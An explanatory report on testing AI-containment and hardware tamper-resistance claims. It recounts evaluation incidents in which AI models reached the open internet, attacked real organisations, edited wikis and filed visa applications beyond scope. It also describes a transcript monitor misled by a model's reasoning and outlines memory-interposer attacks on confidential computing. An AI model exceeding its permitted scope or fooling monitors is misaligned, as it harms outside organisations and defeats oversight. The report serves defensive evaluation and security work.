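| Believed reach | The exercise's own machines | The range and the whole internet |
| Actual reach | The exercise's machines and the whole internet | The range and the whole internet |

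AISI stresses that no model escaped from its sandbox. This is accurate, because the virtual machines kept the models separate from AISI's other systems, and no model tried to break out of them. The claim "the models cannot reach AISI's own systems" therefore held, but the claim "the models affect only the range" did not. Irregular likewise told Semafor that its own case wasn't a "sandbox escape" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

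Whether a model escaped is the wrong test for a containment claim, since a model can't escape if nobody built a barrier. The organisations at the other end of the connection were affected whether or not it counts as an escape. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run these models without any network sandboxing, although AISI uses fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations.

The actual reach can also grow during a run. OpenAI (2026) reports that this happened when a supporting service on the edge of its sandbox became a way out and led to a breach at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The service was one of the package sources counted earlier with the control plane.

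Later disclosures involved more than hacking tests. Willison's list includes a finding by the Wikimedia Foundation that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, and a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. Both involve an ambiguity in the phrase "web access", which people tend to picture as reading pages, though many pages also accept edits, forms and uploads. A containment claim for a model with web access should therefore state whether the model can send data as well as fetch it.

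### Two rates that can't be compared

Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%), while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but the ratio doesn't measure how well each organization contained its models or how dangerous those models were.

Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, whether or not it succeeded. The most serious attempts AISI counted failed, so its total might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

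AISI and Anthropic also used different denominators. All of AISI's 122 runs had a working internet connection. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained one, and Anthropic doesn't say how many actually had an open route. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be 0.6%. The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, but it can't simply be added to the calculation because its transcripts were outside the original 141,006.

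AISI's figure also depends on which models it tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and 17 of the 19 actions. The other two actions came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs, a rate of 21%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in the remaining 44 runs. Testing the same models in different proportions could have halved or doubled AISI's overall rate.

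The runs were also not independent of one another. Some of AISI's agents found and used public messages and accounts that earlier agents had left, and four of Anthropic's six runs repeated the same exercise. Ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate accidents would be.

Irregular gives a third incident rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate this low, waiting for incidents is a very poor way to check containment. If an open environment produces an incident in 1 run in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs has a 61% chance of producing none (0.9999^5000). The evaluators could finish the batch and see nothing wrong even though every machine was connected to the internet. Trying to connect from inside the sandbox would have shown the problem in seconds.

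### What each organisation blames

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test and gives the model its tools, and an alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what the developer wants. Anthropic had a reasonable case, because it had given the models false information about their surroundings and told them to attack something, and the path to the internet was open. Its newest model also stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

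A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed operations but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it carry on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The fuller assessment that followed calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. It is also less confident than the July report about what Claude had believed. The July report had relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning.

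Anthropic's experiments support the change of view. Researchers took the results Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies classed 79% of them as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the run. When researchers edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might be real but still acted in much the same way. It abandoned the target only when it was told unambiguously that the target was live.

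The encouraging result from July also looks weaker now. Researchers replayed the newest model's run many times from the point where it had originally stopped, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

The operational explanation still matters more for a claim of containment. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Alignment matters once containment has failed, because it affects how much damage follows. In a simulated exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures may be too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour and the models were right whenever they concluded that the setting was fake. Even so, an improvement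 from 82% to about 30% does not justify counting a model's good behaviour as part of its containment.

Irregular blames human error in choosing the company name, along with internet access it had unintentionally left on. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gives few details of how it has fixed the problem. Anthropic describes the cause as both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. These causes need different remedies. Comparing written descriptions of the set-up would help if the companies understood it differently, but only a test of the machines could correct a mistake they shared.

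AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour, including the models' persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within the permitted scope, although models also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed. The monitoring wasn't designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI also hadn't prohibited the behaviour, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. Out-Law notes that the technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible factor.

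AISI saw only a few events, under unusual conditions that its own design had partly created, and it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when, if ever, the models recognised that they were dealing with real people. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it accepts as a management failure that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is why Pellworth put a more capable model on its list of events that reopen the question of where the boundary lies.

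### Testing the isolation before every run

Anthropic now wants every cyber evaluation to run, by default, in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the interface through which programs send text to the model and get its responses. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and somebody must verify the whole configuration before each evaluation. Evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox.

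An evaluator can check for a failure of isolation by sending a harmless test message from inside the sandbox to an outside machine that the evaluator controls. If the message arrives, isolation has failed. The evaluator has to repeat the test from every machine in the exercise. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target machines had the open connection, so a test from the model's own machine might have missed it. The test should also cover less obvious kinds of traffic, such as DNS lookups.

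A sandbox can appear sealed only because the test is broken. If the outside machine is switched off, for example, no message will arrive even if the sandbox has network access. The evaluator should therefore run the same test from a computer that is known to be online, and trust a negative result from the sandbox only if that second test succeeds.

The result also goes out of date. Anthropic's affected runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. In one, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model then searched for it elsewhere. A check at the start can't detect a change on the second day, so long runs need repeated tests. The outside world can change too. Someone can register a fictional domain name after the evaluator has chosen it, so Irregular plans to recheck its scenarios before each run.

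Anthropic and AISI both now check that each exercise has a solution, because models that can't find one tend to look elsewhere. The check fails visibly when a known solution doesn't work or the target doesn't respond. The model also needs a working way to give up. In the January incident, the early Opus 4.6 model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working, and the model tried seven more times. When researchers replayed a different incident and gave the newest model a clear way to stop, it stopped every time, within four turns of losing its target.

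### Phrasing limits as instructions

Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The older wording is a claim about the network that becomes false if somebody leaves a connection open, and a model that relies on it may then mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The recommended wording is an instruction, so it applies whether or not a connection is open.

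Replays of the incidents give some idea of how much wording can affect a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In unaltered replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading data. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

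The effect can fade quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it, immediately before its next action, which systems were in scope. When the reminder was three turns old, it stopped only 40% of the time. The original run had more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt would soon have been much older than that. But these replays began when the model was already well off course, and an instruction that applied from the start might work better.

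A colleague who hasn't worked on the test can check the wording by reading the prompt and then sorting a list of addresses into allowed and forbidden. If the colleague can't place an address, the prompt has a gap. AISI's prompt would have failed this check on nearly every address on the internet. The simplest fix is to add that everything not listed is out of scope.

A containment claim can be well worded and still be false. If a model obeys an instruction to stay off an open network, the evaluator learns that the model followed the instruction, but the network is still open to it.

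### Monitoring while the model runs

The models in AISI's runs began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the models had already had up to three days to act. AISI and Anthropic have both since turned to monitoring that can intervene during a run. Anthropic's version blocks an attempt to leave the sandbox before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

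Irregular explains that this is difficult because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of activity that looks suspicious but is nearly all legitimate, and most monitoring tools flag it anyway. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three of the July incidents, but within the first few pages of instructions, simply because the task was to hack something. An evaluator who used those filters could not run the test.

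A monitor that uses more judgement can make subtler mistakes. Anthropic tested a system in which one Claude model reviews another's transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and led the monitor to the same conclusion. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning is not a complete solution, however, because in the newest model's incident the monitor depended on the model's own remarks about the harm it had done.

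A much simpler monitor is enough for a network that is supposed to be closed. It compares every outgoing connection with a short list of permitted ones and stops the run if it finds one that isn't on the list. It doesn't have to check the model's intentions or whether the target is real.

That option isn't available when the internet is open on purpose. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it could underestimate what a model would do for them. The argument has some merit, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. But evaluators can often put copies of the necessary tools inside the sandbox. Where they can't, they can claim only that "we will notice and stop a run that goes out of scope". When a test needs internet access, Anthropic now intends to decide with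 the evaluator whether they can reliably notice and stop such a run.

Either kind of monitor needs a drill. The evaluator plants a harmless forbidden action at an unannounced time and measures how long the run takes to stop. Monitoring fails the drill if it misses the action, or if the alert arrives promptly but nobody reads it over the weekend.

### Holding contractors to the same rules

Anthropic admits that its security work earlier in 2026 overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by other companies. It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after an evaluation. It now requires every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the checks described above, and applies the same checks to its own tests. OpenAI promised a review of how it agrees scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Irregular plans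 to document each exercise's set-up with its customers.

A shared document is useful, but it might not have prevented these incidents. If Anthropic is right that neither company knew about the open connection, both would have written "no internet access" and their versions would have matched. The developer therefore needs permission to run its own connection test inside the contractor's environment. The check fails if the contractor refuses, if the test reaches the internet, or if the contractor can't produce network records for a run the developer picks at random.

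The agreement should also cover how quickly the contractor tells other customers about an incident. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Two days is a long time when other customers may still be running tests in the same environment, so the contract could require the contractor to suspend a shared environment for everyone as soon as one customer reports a breach.

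These checks take time that evaluators may not have. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. A developer that sets such a deadline and also demands thorough isolation tests is asking its contractor to choose between the two.

### What an air-gap claim has to list

Strictly speaking, an air gap means that a group of machines has no network connection to anything else. The sandbox in the arrangement Anthropic recommends stays connected to the model's API, so it isn't air-gapped. The model runs outside the sandbox, on the developer's servers, and the sandbox holds only the computers on which the model's commands take effect. This can be good containment, but a customer who hears "air-gapped" will imagine machines with no outside connection.

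Somebody can test an air-gap claim only if it lists:

- every machine inside, including target machines, storage and management controllers
- every permitted connection, with its direction, what it carries and what else it would allow (for a true air gap, this list is empty)
- equipment that touches both sides, such as a monitoring server or a contractor's maintenance line
- wireless hardware, and the rules for drives, phones and laptops that people carry in and out
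- the dates the claim covers and the changes that would end it early
- the tests behind it, with who ran them, from which machines and with what result

Suppose Pellworth adds tools to its assistant and wants to test them safely. If it says only "We test in an air-gapped environment," a customer has nothing to check. It could instead say, "From 7 to 9 December, the twelve machines on this list can't exchange data with anything else except the model's API. Nobody may bring a drive or laptop into the room. We test every machine for other connections at the start and every four hours." A connected thirteenth machine, a reply from any outside address other than the API's, or a laptop in the room would each show that the claim was false.

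The list also shows whether the gap is physical. In many sandboxes, the machines are virtual and only a control-plane setting separates their networks from others. Anyone who can change that setting can connect the networks without touching a cable, so "isolated network" would be a more accurate description than "air gap".

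## Judging a claim of tamper resistance

A claim of tamper resistance covers only what is inside a named enclosure, such as a chip's package, a sealed case or a locked cage. If a supplier calls a server "tamper-resistant" without naming the enclosure, a customer can't tell whether the claim covers the memory, the cables or only one small security chip. A tester can't check the claim either, without knowing which enclosure to attack.

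Even when a group of machines is well contained, with no network connection at all, a technician can extract its secrets by opening a server and plugging something into it.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data and hold keys. According to NIST, it applies to modules that federal departments operate or that contractors operate for them. The supplier defines a cryptographic boundary around all the module's parts. Physical security, one of the standard's eleven areas, concerns what somebody could do to the parts within that boundary.

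Summaries by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, the chipmaker AMD in AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), and a certification consultancy in Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* describe four levels:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong case that detects when someone opens a cover or door, and responds |
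| 4 | Detection of and response to tampering, including attacks that use heat, cold or abnormal voltage |

At Level 2, a broken seal shows that somebody has opened the module. At Level 3, the module has to react, usually by erasing its keys before the intruder can read them. This difference matters a great deal for secrets, because an intruder could read them days before an inspector finds the broken seal. atsec (2024) adds that seals at Levels 3 and 4 must now be individually identifiable, which makes it harder for an intruder to replace a broken seal with a new one from the same roll.

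According to Corsec, where a company draws the boundary affects its route to a certificate. A company can honestly choose a small boundary, which is usually easier to certify, but a salesperson can easily present the certificate as covering parts outside it. Suppose a cloud provider keeps the key to a model's weights in a Level 3 module. To run the model, a server has to decrypt the weights and load them into its own memory, outside the module. The claim "Level 3 hardware protects your weights" is then true only of the stored file. Software with no hardware of its own can also get a certificate, although it has no physical case to seal.

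### A paperclip and a certified card terminal

In 2008, British shops read bank cards with terminals that had passed an extensive certification process and contained tamper switches to protect the secrets inside. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, and found a way to steal card details and PINs from both.

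Part of the line that carries data between the card's chip and the terminal's processor ran outside the area protected by the tamper switches, so reading the data didn't require defeating the switches. According to the University of Cambridge, the card sends its details to the terminal, and the terminal sends the customer's PIN to the card for checking, both without encryption. With the details and the PIN, a thief can copy the card's magnetic stripe and use the copy.

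On the Ingenico terminal, the researchers reached the line through a compartment that users could open to change a SIM card. According to the paper, as quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, an attack that should have cost $25,000 "needed just a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire". Attaching these items took a few minutes with practice.

The enclosure protected the processor, but customers cared about the PIN, which travelled outside the enclosure every time they paid. A certifier who began with the claim "a thief can't learn the PIN from this terminal" would have had to follow the PIN along the line. Starting with the case, a certifier could inspect every switch in it and still miss the problem. Encrypting the exchange would have fixed the design without a bigger case.

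### Keeping a model secret from the machine's owner

A developer that runs its model on rented servers has a similar problem, because the weights have to move between the processor, memory and GPUs of someone else's machine. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights secret even from the machine's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's SGX is designed to protect part of a program.

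*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel's and Nvidia's parts work together. With a developer's encrypted weights as the secret, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. The owner's hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, starts a protected one. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement.
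3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode. The hardware encrypts the link between processor and GPU, and the links between GPUs if there are several.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, and the GPU signs one about its own firmware and settings. This is attestation. Each signature traces back to a key that the chip's maker vouches for.
5. The developer's server checks both signatures and compares the measurements with the expected ones. If everything matches, it sends the key to the protected machine over an encrypted connection.
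6. The protected machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.

If this works, the owner's administrators can stop the model but can't read it. The developer has to trust Intel and Nvidia instead of the hypervisor and the host's operating system. Nvidia's system is hard to verify because it is proprietary and very complex, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of the system, points out.

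The GPU's memory and the processor's main memory are also protected differently. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because the GPU reads them for every answer and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Only access rules keep other programs out. This memory is built into the same package as the GPU, so someone with simple tools can't easily reach the connection between them. The processor's main memory is encrypted, but a technician can pull its modules out of their slots by hand.

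### Reading and replacing protected memory

Four attacks published between September 2025 and September 2026 exploit those slots. In each, the attacker puts a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or change the signals passing through.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and extended it to newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attack, developed by a team that includes a Google researcher.

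| Attack | Cost of parts | Affected systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, and the ability to corrupt it or replay old contents |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The server's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD protected machine |
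| DDRop | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | On TDX, the contents of protected machines and forged attestation |

The DDR5 attacks matter more for new AI servers, since DDR4 is older memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists third-generation Xeon processors as the ones vulnerable to the two DDR4 attacks, and fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors as the ones vulnerable to TEE.fail. Buying a newer server therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

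Physical access alone isn't enough for these attacks. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, so they altered the operating system to put the data they wanted on the module they were watching. De Meulemeester and colleagues assume control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware as well as one brief visit to the server. The machine's owner has both physical access and control of this software, while a burglar would have only physical access.

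TEE.fail works because of how server processors encrypt memory. The encryption uses the data's address but no value that changes with each write. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data written to the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise when data repeats at that address without being able to decrypt it.

That is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a report, the processor multiplies a public value by a secret number, working through the number a few bits at a time. At each step, those bits determine which entry it uses from a table it has just calculated. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry, watched which one the processor used at each step, and so reconstructed the number. If a program takes four bits at a time, for example, the table has 2⁴ = 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 steps. Anyone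 with the secret number and the finished signature can calculate the signing key, so the researchers needed to watch only one signature.

An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Reported times for the attack range from three minutes, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. A technician replacing a faulty part could plausibly spend that long at an open server.

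DDRop uses an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write without alerting the processor, which later reads the old contents as if they were new. The attack doesn't need to recognise anything, and encryption doesn't reveal it because the old contents still decrypt properly.

In one demonstration on TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to corrupt the settings of a victim's protected virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning on debug mode, so if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The hypervisor could then copy the machine's memory through the normal debugging interface and restore the original settings, without changing the victim's attestation. In another demonstration, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate one, so a machine with a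 backdoor would pass attestation. A stronger memory-protection mode in TDX stops the debug attack but not the forged measurement.

Older DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, so an alert operator might have noticed them. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and anyone can download the plans. The $159 figure excludes research and assembly labour.

Physical access isn't always necessary, either. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor can read a protected machine's memory on AMD SEV-SNP or forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts the secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. All these attacks require an attacker who controls the host, unlike the memory faults that another customer's job can cause.

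### A genuine report from someone else's GPU

None of the four attacks breaks into a GPU, but TEE.fail still defeated Nvidia's attestation. A GPU's report is useful only if the customer knows which computer the GPU is in, and the software the researchers tested relied on the CPU's report to establish that.

Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel key to sign any report about the processor. They then presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, accepted the two reports even though the work ran with no protection. A developer who relied on such reports would send the key to its weights to the attacker. As with the card terminal, the link between the parts failed even though the protected part worked.

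An attacker can buy a server of the same kind as the one the developer rents, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign reports for an unprotected machine. The check in step 5 will accept those reports if it accepts reports from any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor. The boundary for the claim "nobody else can read the weights" then includes every such processor in the world, and the guards at one data centre protect only a few of them.

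The attacker also has to get the developer to connect to the false machine. A dishonest provider can arrange that, and someone on the network may be able to as well, according to work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. None prevented a relay, in which the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected products include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. Attestation identifies the software, but by itself doesn't show which machine is running it or where that machine is.

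### When "out of scope" is a fair answer

Intel says physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and doesn't plan to provide mitigations. Both companies had published this exclusion before TEE.fail.

Intel had good engineering reasons for this design. Its older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because the encryption changed with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The server version supports a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, and large models need the extra memory. Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the encryption of existing processors with an update.

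The answer is also reasonable for a guarded site whose owner is honest, because the attacker there is an outsider who would have to get into the hall, find the right server, open it and also control its software. Confidential computing is still useful there, since a hacker who takes over the hypervisor from another country can't install an interposer.

Excluding physical attacks is a poor answer when the suspected attacker is the site's owner, who can walk up to the machine, controls its software, and has months to try. KU Leuven says these technologies are meant to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself". With physical attacks excluded, the customer is in effect protected only against a cloud provider that never opens its own servers.

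Chuang and colleagues give the example of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its users rely on TDX so that they don't have to trust whoever operates the machines. An operator with an interposer could learn the system's secrets and profit by acting ahead of users' transactions without being detected. In networks that let anyone join with a machine at home, the physical security that Intel and AMD assume may not exist.

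Dishonest employees are harder to stop, because a guard who checks badges will let the technician in. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. An honest provider may still employ someone who fits an interposer, or have to obey a court order to fit one.

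The exclusion of physical attacks isn't inevitable. In November 2026 AMD announced versions of its Versal chips designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. A customer can therefore reasonably ask for similar protection in a server processor, although Versal chips go into specialised equipment and don't show that a processor with a terabyte of removable memory could have it at an acceptable price.

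Researchers often adopt the chipmakers' exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a design that uses attestation to prove facts about a model, excludes interposers and physical GPU swapping. Someone who reads only that the proof is "hardware-backed" wouldn't know about these exclusions.

### Moving the enclosure outward

If the chip's package is too small an enclosure, something larger has to protect what lies outside it. The simplest proposal is a list of approved processors. Each processor has its own identity, so the developer's key server can refuse every processor except, say, the eight in the servers the developer rents. A key stolen from any other server is then useless. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists for processors in places known to be physically secure, and report that several cryptocurrency projects are introducing them.

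A list of machines needs somebody to vouch for where they are. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure customers that a protected machine runs in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* has an organisation endorse the machines it operates. Both approaches bring people back into the boundary, because whoever maintains the records can add a bad machine, and an accurate record becomes false if somebody takes a server out of the building, even for an afternoon. These weaknesses don't make the approach wrong, because it requires guarding only eight processors, which is an ordinary task, instead of every Intel processor, which is impossible.

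A claim of tamper resistance gives no protection against an owner who both runs the facility and vouches for it. A developer that distrusts the owner needs a different party to vouch for the facility, and that party needs the right to inspect the servers unannounced.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a check that needs no help from the owner or the chipmaker. A customer's own program measures small timing differences in a GPU's memory, which act as a fingerprint, and combines them with evidence of the GPU's position on the network. This could reveal that a provider has substituted a different card. However, the GPU's network position doesn't establish which building it is in, and the method can't detect an interposer installed in the correct server.

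A sealed rack would guard against the interposer itself by applying the ideas in FIPS 140-3 to a much larger enclosure. At the least, it would have numbered seals on its doors and panels, checked by an independent inspector. A stronger design would have sensors that cut the power and revoke the servers' access to keys as soon as a door opens. For a claim of secrecy, the sensors matter much more than the seals, because the TEE.fail attack takes only minutes and could be over before anyone inspects the seals.

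Racks are harder to seal than card terminals because people have to repair them. If staff open each rack once a month, a site with 1,000 racks has about 33 openings a day, and after each one somebody trustworthy has to check the memory slots before the servers get their keys back. Coolant hoses and power cables also need holes in the enclosure, and the designers have to make sure nobody can reach a memory slot through them. Sealing a small group of racks for the most valuable weights seems practical, but sealing a whole site would require far fewer repairs or many more inspectors.

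### Chip location checks and the Chip Security Act

The time a chip takes to reply to a message from a computer at a known place can help show where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. Someone faking the location can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Frankfurt and Singapore are about 10,000 kilometres apart, so a reply from a chip in Singapore would take at least 100 milliseconds to reach a computer in Frankfurt, too long to show that the chip is in Germany.

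The location check depends on tamper resistance because the chip must sign its reply. If somebody extracts the signing key, a computer in Germany can sign replies for a chip in Singapore. The check also cannot identify a building, because a guarded hall and the warehouse next door give nearly the same delay. It is therefore good evidence of which country the chip is in, but almost no evidence of who can open the server.

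The US Congress cares about which country a chip is in because it wants to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, but the bill was not yet law on 3 December 2026.

The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Rehman notes that the department could choose among several mechanisms, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise,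 objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a smuggler could rearrange the hall beforehand. This objection is sound and applies equally to seals on racks.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill by October. The Act is one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate version. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China that members want in the final package.

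The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

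Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which monitors GPUs and checks their integrity, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on about 1 December, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the service to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department. This requirement makes it harder to argue that no location check is feasible, but it doesn't show how well this one would withstand an owner who wants to cheat.

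Neither the bill nor Nvidia's requirement would do much to protect a developer's weights. A chip in an approved country passes the check even if its owner has put an interposer beside it.

### Questions for a vendor

Pellworth is the invented company with a secret adapter. Its GPU provider offers to run the assistant with confidential computing for a higher price, and promises, "Your model runs in tamper-resistant hardware. Nobody else can read it, including us."

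Pellworth asks six questions before it signs. The answers here are invented too, but none is unusual.

| Question | Provider's answer | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the enclosure? | The packages of the processor and the GPU | Main memory is outside it |
| What protects data outside the enclosure? | Encryption by the processor | TEE.fail and DDRop both get around this |
| Who can open a server, and who can administer one? | Fourteen technicians and nine engineers, with three people in both groups | Any of those three could carry out the attack alone |
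| What happens when somebody opens a server? | The door to the hall records a badge | Nobody would know which server it was |
| Which processors can pass attestation? | Any genuine one with current firmware | A key stolen from a server anywhere would work |
| Who checks replacement memory? | Nobody | An interposer could arrive with a repair |

The words "including us" must be removed, because the provider owns the servers and controls their software, so as a company it could read the adapter. Pellworth's threat model already assumes that the provider is honest as a company, so Pellworth loses only a false assurance. But the threat model does include any single dishonest employee, and three people could be that employee.

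Pellworth can deal with the fifth answer on its own by setting its key server to accept only the processors in the servers it rents. The provider has to deal with the others. It could take administrator rights away from anyone who can open a server, and require a physical security key for administrator logins so that a technician can't get in with a stolen password. Two people could attend every opening and check the slots and any new memory before closing the lid. Pellworth's key server would refuse the opened server until both had signed the record.

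The offer is worth considering even without these changes, because most of the criminals Pellworth worries about will never have physical access to the rack. Attestation should stop the attack through the chiller controller, since the criminal's altered software would have a different measurement and Pellworth's key server would not release the key to it.

If the provider agrees to the changes, it can make the narrower promise that no single employee of its own can read Pellworth's adapter on these eight servers, provided that two people attend every opening and nobody who can open a server can administer it. Pellworth can check this by picking one of the eight without warning and asking for the record of its last opening, with the two names on it, and the current list of administrators. It can then ask the provider to open that server while Pellworth's engineer watches whether the key server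 cuts off the opened machine.
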